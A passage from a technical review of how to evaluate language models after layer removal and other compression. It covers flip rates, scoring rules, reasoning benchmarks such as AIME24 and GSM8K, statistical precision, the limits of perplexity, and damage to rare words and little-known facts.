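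Newer work uses the term "flip" for any change in the most probable next token, whether or not the text has a right answer. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often flips occurred in 802 copies of 19 open models, compressed or deliberately perturbed using nine methods, including layer removal. The flip rate closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, with 95 percent of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. In the table above, total variation is 0.34 and option A keeps its lead, but if probabilities moved this much on average over a long text, about a third of the top choices would probably change.

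Some flips come from rounding. Felicio found that in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the two leading tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16 percent of positions, and such ties accounted for most of the flips under the smallest perturbations. A flip rate of 1 percent may therefore reflect very little change in the model. Felicio also cautions that closeness to the original model and accuracy on a task don't always change together, so neither can replace the other as a measure.

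### One exam under three scoring rules

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the same MMLU questions in three ways. They removed layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and plotted the effect against layer position under each protocol. The first protocol compared the likelihoods of the listed options, the second scored the answer token by token as a continuation of the prompt, and the third let the model write freely until it reached a final answer.

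Under both likelihood protocols, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage, and most of the other layers looked removable. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Someone who used only likelihood scoring would have called many of those layers dispensable for MMLU, but the results would have supported that claim only for MMLU scored by likelihood.

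Song and colleagues attribute the extra drops to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long passages, but the comparison doesn't fully establish this. To get credit for a written answer, a model also has to follow the instructions, state its choice in a form the grader recognizes, and stop. Removing a layer could disrupt any of these without affecting the reasoning, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the reasoning failed. Llama-2-70B's flat score on chain-of-thought MMLU also suggests that writing out an answer does not by itself make every model sensitive to layer removal.

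Results on two mathematics tests are consistent with the MMLU result. On MathQA, a multiple-choice set that Song and colleagues scored by likelihood, removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its answers, the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by about 60 points. The tests differ in their questions as well as their scoring, so the gap does not measure the effect of scoring alone.

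In Qwen3-8B, GSM8K scores fell especially sharply when layer 6, 23 or 35 was removed, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. The worst losses exceeded 50 points. Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers (counting from zero), and pruning rules generally keep the final layer, so its importance on GSM8K is not specific evidence about reasoning.

### Gathering the options and choosing among them

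At the end of an MMLU prompt, a model has to recognize that the answer should be A, B, C or D, and pick one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) traced when each happens in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using a tuned lens, a trained linear map that converts the residual stream after any layer into a prediction of the next token. The four letters usually became the top-ranked predictions within the first half of the layers. In the later layers, the top rank shifted among the four letters until the model settled on its answer.

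The lens is a separate trained tool, so Gupta and colleagues checked the result by changing the model's activations directly. They ran a sentiment question, whose possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied the residual-stream vector from one layer into the same layer during an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a later one. The change occurred at about the depth where they had located the boundary between the two phases with the lens.

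Llama-2 keeps its MMLU accuracy with more than a third of its layers removed, most of them deep ones. This is compatible with models choosing their answers in the later half if many later layers each adjust the choice slightly. Removing some of them would then shrink the margin, as in the worked example, without changing which letter leads. The copying experiment shows that the vector at a late layer already carries a particular set of answers, but not that every layer after that point is necessary. Gupta and colleagues also tracked the answer that the model went on to give, so their curves show where the model makes its choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

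The collapse to 25 percent would then be the point where the model can no longer choose among the options. Likelihood scoring cannot confirm this, because the evaluator compares only the four letters, so even a model that would never have written a letter gets about a quarter of the questions right. Letting the shortened model write its answer would help to distinguish a failure to produce one of the four letters from a failure to choose the right one. If it still writes A, B, C or D but is right only a quarter of the time, it can still limit its answer to the options but can no longer choose among them.

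### Contest mathematics and thinking budgets

The largest gap between an ordinary benchmark and a demanding one appears in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a 28-layer model fine-tuned for such reasoning. They removed layers by Block Influence, removed the deepest layers first, or merged the weights of neighboring layers with LaCo.

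Removing layers from Qwen3-8B by Block Influence lowered MMLU accuracy only gradually. On AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy dropped sharply after one layer was removed and was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never correct.

In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues limited how many tokens the model could use for thinking and sampled answers with three different seeds. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, averaged over the three pruning methods.

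| Thinking budget (tokens) | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 31.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

With one layer removed, the model still solved many problems and still gained from thinking longer. This was milder than the sharp drop after one removal in the comparison with MMLU. With two layers removed, increasing the thinking budget sixteenfold added only seven points. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile. Removing one layer clearly weakened its gains from longer thinking, and after two removals its accuracy stayed flat or declined as the budget grew.

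GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, was an exception. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B scored close to the intact model and sometimes slightly above it, even though it was allowed the same long reasoning. Long reasoning therefore does not guarantee that removing a layer will lower the score. Each GPQA question has four options, so the model can get about 25% right by guessing and can recover from an imprecise calculation by picking the nearest answer.

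Wang and colleagues also measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for values of k up to 32. More attempts helped the pruned Qwen3-8B, but they did not close the gap with the intact model after removing two or more layers. If every AIME problem had a 15 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, 32 attempts would solve more than 99 percent of them. The remaining gap suggests that the pruned model can now almost never solve some problems, though it still solves others fairly often.

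Much of the failed text was repetitive. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appeared in it at least ten times. Removing the layer with the lowest Block Influence raised the share of looping outputs from 0.30 to 0.83 in s1.1-7B and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. Removing a second layer raised Qwen3-8B's share to 1.0. Merging layers did not raise Qwen3-8B's share above that of the intact model: it was 0.03 after one merge and 0.10 after two.

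The choice of layers could partly explain these results. Wang and colleagues computed Block Influence on PG19, a collection of books, which ranked layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B as the first to remove. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the same score ranked layers 2, 3 and 1 first. To check whether any layer was safe to remove, they removed each layer, one at a time, and repeated the AIME24 test. Most removals caused a substantial loss, so an unlucky choice is a less likely explanation for the damage from removing one layer.

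### Single removals on math, code and summaries

A contest test doesn't show whether removing layers harms writing in general or only certain kinds. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each shortened model on GSM8K, XSum news summaries, and HumanEval+, in which the model writes short Python functions that are then run against tests.

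Removing certain layers caused steep drops on GSM8K and HumanEval+, at depths that differed between model families and between tasks. XSum scores stayed largely stable, except when the removal damaged the model's writing in general. Removing some early layers of Qwen or some deeper layers of Llama had minimal effect, so a test with written answers does not make every layer appear necessary. Layers that look redundant on these benchmarks may not be redundant on harder ones. A fine-tuned descendant of the same Qwen model, s1.1-7B, lost accuracy on AIME24 when almost any single layer was removed.

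XSum scores stayed stable in the newer experiment, which removed one layer from more recent models. Men and colleagues found a near-total loss on XSum, but they removed nine layers at once. A summary can probably absorb one small disturbance more easily than a calculation can, so XSum is useful for testing heavy pruning, and GSM8K and code can be used to detect the loss of one layer.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how repetitive each model's text became, so we can check whether loops explain the failures. In Qwen, removing layer 2 increased repetition and lowered the scores. But in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent after many of the removals that sharply lowered scores. In Mistral, removing layer 24 greatly increased repetition without lowering the task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling. Counting loops in that case would have overstated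 the damage to problem solving.

Some code failures were very specific. With layer 23 removed, Qwen wrote many more functions with unbalanced parentheses. One missing bracket makes a program fail every test, even if its approach is sensible, but barely affects the quality of a summary.

### Do long answers only multiply small errors?

A long answer gives small errors many chances to do harm, so one could argue that long tests exaggerate the damage. Suppose that each token is right with probability 0.999, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. A 2,000-token solution then succeeds with probability

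0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

With a probability of 0.9999 per token, the same calculation gives 0.82. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per token could therefore lower the success rate from 82 to 14 percent, yet be too small to detect on a one-token exam. Removing the layer might cause such a drop just by adding a little noise everywhere, even if the layer has no special role in reasoning.

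If correct, this account would help explain why the model fails at contest mathematics without the layer, but it would not make the layer dispensable for that task. The calculation also assumes that every token is critical and that the model never corrects itself. Wang and colleagues had another language model count such corrections in the AIME24 answers of s1.1-7B, after filtering out unproductive loops. On average, s1.1-7B checked its own work 2.17 times when intact and 0.87 times after the layer with the lowest Block Influence was removed. Errors would compound faster in a model that checks itself less.

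Wang and colleagues also tried to restore the performance of the pruned Qwen3-8B by changing how it sampled. Temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best but did not bring it back to the intact model's level. With one layer removed, a strong penalty on repeated tokens lowered AIME24 accuracy from 47.8 to 12.2 percent at the largest budget. Discouraging loops evidently does not repair the calculation the model was failing to do, and it may also block legitimate repetition, since a proof has to reuse its symbols.

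Shrestha and colleagues addressed the question more directly by scoring only the first token of each answer. They gave each model 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, compared the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9, and counted a problem as solved if the right digit had the highest probability. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered both the accuracy and the log-probability of the right digit. Accumulated errors can't explain this drop, because the model hadn't yet written any tokens that could be wrong.

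The layers whose removal damaged one-token arithmetic in Llama tended to be the same ones whose removal damaged GSM8K. One pruned model's fluent answer to a word problem shows how the two can be connected. The model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs each per day, but then multiplied incorrectly, writing 32 × 6 = 364.

This is evidence that removing layers directly damages arithmetic ability, though accumulated errors may also contribute. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers at similar depths hurt both arithmetic and GSM8K performance, but we can't infer from this what share of the GSM8K failures began with an arithmetic error. Both causes may well contribute to failures on longer contest problems.

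The arithmetic test also shows that likelihood scoring alone does not make a test insensitive. It uses likelihood scoring, with ten listed answers and a single token to predict, yet it registered the damage. Scoring a written answer often makes a test more sensitive, but a short test can be sensitive too if it requires a computation that the removed layer helped perform.

### Sensitivity and precision

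A test is sensitive if damage changes its score by a lot. It is precise if chance changes its score by only a little. For a test of n independent questions and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. The table gives the standard error at an accuracy of 50 percent, where it is largest.

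| Test | Questions | Score from guessing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25% | 0.4 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | near 0% | 2.2 points |
| One-token arithmetic | 200 | 10% | 3.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | 3.6 points |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.1% | 9.1 points |

MMLU can detect a drop of 2 points, but removing layers may do serious damage without lowering the score that much. AIME24 often shows that damage, but each problem is worth 3.3 points and the 95 percent interval for a single run is about 18 points either way. Chance could easily produce the slight improvements on GPQA Diamond after one removal, as well as the modest differences between layers on AIME24 when they are removed one at a time. When someone tests dozens of layers, a few will look unusually bad or good by luck.

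Wang and colleagues' results show roughly how noisy the scores are. They varied temperature and two kinds of repetition penalty in three separate sweeps, each of which appears to include the same default setting. For Qwen3-8B with two layers removed and a budget of 1,024 tokens, the three default scores were 10.7, 16.7 and 20.0 percent. At most budgets, the drop from one removal to two is far larger than this spread, so it is credible. After two removals, most of the changes from one budget to the next are too small relative to the spread to be credible.

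Running several seeds reduces the noise from random sampling of text but does not add new problems. Ninety answers to 30 problems give a better estimate of how the model does on those 30 problems, but a much less reliable estimate of how it does on contest mathematics in general than answers to 90 different problems would.

The experimenter can gain precision at no cost by comparing the intact and shortened models question by question. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about

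√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose removing layers turns 700 correct MMLU answers wrong and 700 wrong answers correct. The standard error of the change in score is 0.27 points, whereas treating the two scores as unrelated samples would give about 0.6. On AIME, suppose the intact model solves 20 problems and the shortened model solves 8, having lost 13 and gained one. The change is −40 points, with a standard error of about 10. Thirty problems are enough to detect a loss that large, but too few to show that removing a layer lowers the score by no more than 5 points.

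### Assembling a test set

1. Write down the claim and the tolerance before running anything. If the claim is about using the model for a particular job, include examples of that job.
2. Run the intact model first. Discard any test on which it scores close to chance, and report the other scores as points above chance as well as raw accuracy.
3. Score at least one set of questions both by likelihood and from written answers. Count separately the written answers that the grader could not read, those that loop, and those that are readable but wrong.
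4. Vary the length of the answer and the kind of work separately. One-token arithmetic, GSM8K, contest problems, code and news summaries together make it easier to tell a loss of calculation from a loss of fluency or an effect of length.
5. Save every answer, with the probabilities of the options where the test has them. Report gains and losses separately. Run the intact model a second time with a harmless change, such as a different numerical precision, to see how many answers flip without any removal.
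6. Choose the number of questions from the smallest drop that matters. With a flip rate f and a drop d, both written as fractions, about 8f/d² questions give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. A 2-point drop with 10 percent of answers flipping needs about 2,000 questions. A 10-point drop with 25 percent flipping needs about 200.
7. Keep the questions used to select layers out of the final test. For small sets such as AIME, add problems from other years before adding more seeds.

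## Reading perplexity and other averages

Perplexity changes with the probability of the correct next token, so it often reveals damage that doesn't change a multiple-choice score. But it is computed from an average over every token in a test text, so a small rise can mean slight damage everywhere or severe damage in a few places.

### Damage to one token in a hundred

Take a model with a perplexity of 8.00, which corresponds to an average loss of 2.08 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Suppose that removing a layer raises the loss by 2 nats on 1 percent of the tokens and changes nothing else. The average loss rises by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and perplexity becomes

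8.00 × e^0.02 ≈ 8.16

A 2 percent rise in perplexity can look negligible even when predictions on some tokens get much worse. On the affected tokens, 2 extra nats of loss divide the probability by e², about 7.4, so a token that the intact model predicted with probability 0.90 now gets 0.12. If the same total increase in loss were spread evenly over all tokens, 0.90 would fall only to 0.88, and perplexity would still be 8.16.

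Gains on other tokens can hide even this increase. If the other 99 percent of tokens each became 0.02 nats easier to predict, perplexity would stay at 8.00 to two decimal places.

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, even though how much the damage matters depends on which tokens it affects. Many tokens in a written solution have acceptable substitutes, but the digits of a product, a person's name, the word "not" and a closing bracket usually don't.

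Perplexity also counts each error only once, because the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, a procedure called teacher forcing. A model that writes its own answer has to continue from its mistakes. In the chicken-and-egg problem from Shrestha and colleagues, the pruned model carried its wrong product into the next line and then multiplied that number incorrectly too.

### When loss rises and accuracy holds

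Accuracy can hold steady while loss rises, as long as the correct option stays ahead of the others, as in the four-option example earlier. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* reports an extreme case after removing seven of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, chosen one at a time to preserve a likelihood margin on commonsense questions. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 9.71 to 541, an increase in loss of about 4 nats per token, while accuracy on BoolQ went from 86.57 to 86.39 percent.

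The shortened model could barely predict Wikipedia text, but it chose between "yes" and "no" about as well as before. It did worse on other tasks, with HellaSwag accuracy falling from 74.94 to 52.87 percent. Two other versions of the model, each missing nine layers, had perplexities of 42 and 588, but their average accuracies over six tasks were nearly the same, at 60.62 and 60.11 percent.

The paper also compares how models rank by perplexity and by accuracy. When seven search algorithms chose layers by perplexity, the two rankings of the resulting models agreed only weakly or tended to be opposite. This is modest evidence, since each comparison covers seven models and a single random seed, and the perplexities were often close. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the models' perplexities, averaged over three texts, ranged only from 19.6 to 21.0.

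Accuracy is a thresholded metric, since it changes only when a different option becomes the model's top choice. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this property in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that some apparently sudden gains in larger models come from the choice of metric. Gromov and colleagues cite that paper when contrasting the smooth loss curve of their healed models with the abrupt collapse in MMLU accuracy.

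Thresholds may not explain the whole contrast, because Gromov and colleagues measured loss on web text but accuracy on exam questions. Plotting the loss on the correct letters of the same MMLU questions would help to test this. If that loss rose gradually while accuracy collapsed, it would suggest a threshold effect. A jump in the loss would suggest an abrupt change in what the model can do.

Loss can also change because the model becomes more or less confident. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyze a two-option test on which a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen option the same probability c. Its average loss is

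−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

If a model answers two-choice questions with 80 percent accuracy and always assigns probability c to its chosen answer, raising c from 0.80 to 0.95 increases its average cross-entropy loss from 0.50 to 0.64 without changing any answers. A model with 75 percent accuracy and a c of 0.75 has a loss of 0.56, so it has lower perplexity than the more accurate but overconfident model. Removing a layer that sharpens predictions could therefore lower both perplexity and accuracy.

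### When loss barely moves and a capability fails

A model can have a low average loss and still fail at copying, because one wrong symbol spoils the copy. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a transformer from a broad class can copy every opening stretch of some endless string of bits with complete certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero.

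One test of the idea gave Gemma 3 4B, an intact model, a row of zeros and the same row with a one at the end. As the rows grew longer, the probability of the final one collapsed, while the average losses on the two rows converged. The curves were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted a line break too early, but the arithmetic is simple. If a model is certain of the first 999 bits and gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is only 1.005 even though its copy is wrong.

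Among models with layers removed, the healed Llama-2-70B of Gromov and colleagues comes closest to this pattern. It scored no better than guessing on MMLU, while its loss on web text stayed near the intact model's. The best-known evidence comes from *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLM-KICK, a set of knowledge-intensive tests for compressed models. The paper covers quantization and weight pruning, which sets individual weights to zero and keeps every layer, but not layer removal.

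One study compressed Vicuna, a family of chat models, without retraining it. With the stronger pruning methods, perplexity did not change significantly until 45 to 60 percent of the weights were zero. On FreebaseQA, where a model has to produce a specific fact, the pruned models stayed within 5 percent of the original score with 20 to 25 percent of the weights set to zero, but not with 30 to 35 percent. Beyond that, accuracy fell steeply, though the text remained fluent.

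MMLU scores fell outside the same tolerance at a similar sparsity, but they declined more gently. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the gentler decline to the fact that choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Models with half or more of their weights removed still did well at summarizing a text or answering from documents supplied in the prompt. Removing weights therefore harmed the models' ability to recall facts much more than their ability to use facts they could read.

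*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) applied the LLM-KICK protocol to Qwen3-8B. Zeroing four of every eight consecutive weights cut FreebaseQA accuracy from 50.56 to 1.33 percent and MMLU accuracy from 77.38 to 36.29 percent. A more selective method, in which another language model decided how much to prune each weight matrix, kept 25.16 percent on FreebaseQA and 56.67 percent on MMLU. That is half the original FreebaseQA score and, after subtracting chance, about 60 percent of the original MMLU score. The paper calls individual weight matrices "layers", and neither method removes a transformer block.

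No one appears to have repeated the LLM-KICK comparison directly on models with layers removed, measuring perplexity and FreebaseQA performance on the same models. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* reports both perplexity and task accuracy after layer removal, but its tasks are multiple-choice, so it can't show whether the models still recall facts unaided. The LLM-KICK results are a good reason to distrust a flat perplexity curve, but they don't show which facts, if any, a removed layer held.

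### The tuned-lens deletion test

An early result on transformers shows how much the interpretation of layer removal can depend on the average. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the model. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer caused a "nearly imperceptible" rise in perplexity. They knew of no earlier test of this kind on transformers, and theirs predates ShortGPT by about a year.

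The test is good evidence that Pythia tolerates removing almost any single layer, as measured by average prediction on familiar kinds of text. It does not cover removing several layers, and it includes no tasks. Belrose and colleagues also report the losses only in a plot of all 32 layers. Removing the first layer does so much damage that a rise of a few percent elsewhere could look flat on the plot's scale.

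*No Free Swap* (2026) reports perplexity for GPT-2 Medium, a smaller and older model with 24 layers. The intact model has a perplexity of 19.19 on WikiText-2. Removing layer 5 raised this by 5.1 percent, removing layer 15 by 5.4 percent, and removing layer 13 by 6.5 percent. A 5.1 percent rise in perplexity is an average increase in loss of about 0.05 nats per token. The same average would result if the loss rose by 2 nats on 2.5 percent of tokens and stayed the same on the rest.

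Removing two layers raised perplexity by 11.8 percent, which the paper calls superlinear. But percentage rises in perplexity compound. Two separate rises of 5.1 to 6.5 percent would give a combined rise of 10.5 to 13.4 percent even if the removals did not interact, so the 11.8 percent figure alone is weak evidence of an interaction. Adding the changes in loss instead avoids this compounding.

Removing one layer can lower task scores much further. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports the effects of zeroing single layers in versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30 percent. On mathematics, removing a critical layer reduced performance by 60 to 80 percent of its original level. These models differ from Pythia, so the results don't contradict the tuned-lens test, but they do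 show that its flat curve is a poor basis for predicting how removing a layer will affect mathematics scores.

In the same appendix, Belrose and colleagues give evidence that Pythia's layers are active in the intact model. They compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For every layer, the update pointed against the gradient in at least 95 percent of cases, so it tended to lower the loss. The cosine similarities were small, at most 0.05 in size, but far larger than random vectors with the same number of dimensions would produce. Each layer therefore seems to improve the prediction slightly, which fits a small average rise in loss when one is removed.

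### Measures that keep more detail

An experimenter can recover much of what perplexity conceals by running the intact and shortened models on the same text and comparing them at each position. Let p_t(v) be the probability the intact model gives token v at position t, q_t(v) the probability from the shortened model, and y_t the token that actually comes next. The change in loss at that position is

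Δ_t = ln p_t(y_t) − ln q_t(y_t)

The average of Δ_t over all positions is just the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities. These measures go further:

- KL divergence, over T positions: (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) ln[p_t(v) / q_t(v)]
- A quantile of the loss change: the smallest value that at least a fraction α of the Δ_t do not exceed
- Answer-token loss, over a set A of answer positions: −(1/|A|) Σ_{t∈A} ln q_t(y_t)

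In a hypothetical set of ten worked solutions, each 100 tokens long and ending in a one-token answer, removing a layer lowers the probability of each correct answer from 0.90 to 0.12 but leaves the other 990 predictions unchanged. For each answer, a single wrong token receives the rest of the probability, which rises from 0.10 to 0.88.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average loss | up 0.02 |
| Perplexity | up 2% |
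| KL divergence | 0.016 |
| 95th percentile of loss change | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile of loss change | 2.0 |
| Answer-token loss | 0.11 before, 2.11 after |
| Correct top choices on the answers | 10 of 10 before, 0 of 10 after |

KL divergence equals the expected change in loss on text sampled from the intact model. It therefore accounts for every possible next token, not only the one in the test text, and it needs no answer key. But it measures faithfulness to the intact model, so it also rises when removing a layer corrects a mistake. It is also averaged over positions, so it can be as low as 0.016 even when every answer is wrong. Dutta and colleagues reduce this dilution by averaging KL only over the tokens of multiple-choice options.

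KL values from different texts are hard to compare. Felicio found that, for small changes, the share of changed top choices grows roughly with the square root of KL. If every position has a KL of 0.001, the average square root is 0.032. If 1 percent of positions have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, the average KL is the same, but the average square root is only 0.0032. On GSM8K, most of the divergence comes from a few tokens, so a given average KL means fewer changed choices than on ordinary text. The changed choices may still include the numbers that decide the answer.

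Felicio also compared compression results from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent. KL was lower for the model with the higher flip rate in 11 percent of the comparisons, and total variation was lower for that model in 1 percent. Neither measure requires storing every probability, since using the intact model's 64 most probable tokens and a single total for the rest gave nearly the same values as the full vocabulary.

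Quantiles can reveal concentrated damage if they reach far enough into the tail. In the example, the 95th percentile doesn't show it at all. Extreme quantiles need a lot of text, since only ten tokens in a sample of 10,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile. They also don't distinguish a lost fact from a misspelling in the test text that the shortened model predicts less well. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to read the worst tokens, or group them by type or by how often they occur in training text.

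Answer-token loss is the most direct measure when the answer is short and known. Shrestha and colleagues used a version of it in their one-token arithmetic test. Veličković and colleagues describe a related remedy for long documents, LongPPL by Fang and colleagues (2025), which computes perplexity over far fewer tokens. Answer-token loss doesn't detect mistakes in the working, because the evaluator supplies the correct steps before each answer, or any damage outside the chosen tokens. A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer, because the correct token may still score highest.

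## Checking rare words and little-known facts

Averages can hide damage concentrated in a few cases, so layers that look dispensable on common material may still be needed to handle rare words and recall facts about entities that appear rarely in training text (long-tail knowledge).

The rare-item hypothesis is that removing such a layer damages performance on rare items more than on common ones because the layer contributes something specific to rare items. Greater damage alone wouldn't establish this, since rare items may have smaller margins, in which case almost any disturbance would break them first. The intact model also has to get the rare items right, since otherwise there is no correct answer for the removal to disrupt.

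Rare tokens and rare facts overlap only partly. Almost no text mentions a certain village's first mayor, but his name may consist of two common words, such as John Baker. Nietzsche is well known, but his name contains tokens that seldom occur elsewhere. A layer could help a model spell Nietzsche without storing anything about the mayor.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any low-frequency information, including specialist expertise and languages with little text online. It notes that models often answer questions on these subjects with fluent but false statements instead of expressing doubt.

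### Where rare words first appear

Gupta and colleagues made the observation that most directly suggests the hypothesis. They used the tuned lens to read the top-ranked next token after every layer while models continued Wikipedia passages. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of that text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75 percent of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10 percent of early predictions and roughly four times that share by the last layer.

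Early guesses at rare words were also unreliable. When the top prediction after the first layer was a token outside the thousand most common, the model almost always ended up predicting something else. Predictions of determiners, prepositions and punctuation settled in earlier layers than those of nouns, verbs and adjectives. These results suggest, but do not show, that removing the deeper layers would hurt rare words most.

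That conclusion doesn't follow, partly because of how the lens is trained. It learns to predict the model's final probabilities from an intermediate vector. When that vector doesn't yet single out a word, the lens does best by relying on overall word frequencies. A common word may therefore rank first only because the prediction is still unsettled, and evidence for the lower-ranked rare word may already be building up.

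The other difficulty is that the layer at which a word takes the lead may contribute no more to it than any other layer. Suppose a common word has a logit of 4 throughout, while a rare word starts at 0 and gains 1 from each of six layers. The rare word takes the lead at the fifth layer, but removing that layer leaves it with 5, still ahead. Removing the first layer has exactly the same effect, although the lens would have shown no change of leader there. Readings from the intact model also can't show how removing a layer would change what later layers do.

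### How much of the network a rare word uses

In *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues measured how much of a network each prediction needs. They treated the model as a graph whose edges are the individual updates that attention heads and MLPs add at each token, along with the residual connections. For each prediction they kept only the edges that carry large updates, then measured the total variation between the reduced network's output and the full network's. Repeating this at 15 thresholds gives a curve of error against the share of edges kept. Computation density is the area under it:

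ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

Here s is the share of edges kept and ε(s) is the error at that share. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the density is 0.5. A lower density means a few edges are enough.

Kervadec and colleagues had five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 prompts, then fitted a statistical model that predicts density from a word's frequency and position. In all five, rarer words tended to have higher density. Part of this could come from assigning each word the highest density among its tokens. Rare words usually have more tokens, so their highest value will tend to be larger even if rarity has no effect. Density is also measured over the whole graph, so the extra edges could all lie in layers that pruning keeps.

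A model can use a larger set of connections for rare tokens without using a separate mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a copying task, in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. For tokens in each of four frequency bands, they searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough to do the task. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. But connections found with one band also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Copying requires no stored facts, so this is evidence about rare tokens, not little-known facts.

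Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ablated individual neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 and Pythia models by replacing each neuron's activation with its average. About 1 percent of the neurons had an exceptionally large effect on the loss for rare tokens, and no such group stood out for common tokens. Pruning rules usually protect the last layer, however, so most layer-removal experiments leave these neurons in place. Liu and colleagues also measured the size of the change in loss but not its direction, so their results don't show that the neurons improve predictions.

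A component can affect the probability of every rare token without holding information about any of them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B that influence how closely the output follows overall token frequencies. Removing such a component could make all rare words less likely without affecting the model's knowledge of which rare word fits.

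### An older warning from weight pruning

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) reports what looks like the predicted pattern in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers removed individual weights from the model, trained what remained, and then trained a classifier to identify parts of speech from the model's vectors. This pruning lowered the classifier's accuracy more for rarer tokens.

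But the classifier had its own training data, and many tokens that are rare in that data are also rare in RoBERTa's. Nikoulina and colleagues separated the two effects. For tokens common in the classifier's data, accuracy held nearly steady up to 40 percent pruning, even when the tokens were rare in RoBERTa's data. Accuracy fell more for tokens rare in the classifier's data, and up to 60 percent pruning it made little difference whether those tokens were common in RoBERTa's. At 70 percent, tokens rare in both fell further behind. Much of the apparent damage to rare words therefore came from the classifier having too few training examples of them.

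### A direct test on popular and obscure facts

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested the fact-based half of the hypothesis. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it with a range of methods, including quantization and pruning individual weights. Two methods remove whole layers. One uses ShortGPT's rule but protects the first and last layers. The other chooses layers by combining how much each one changes the residual stream, the size of its weights and a preference for the middle of the network. They used each method to remove layers at five levels, from 5 to 25 percent of the total, with no healing.

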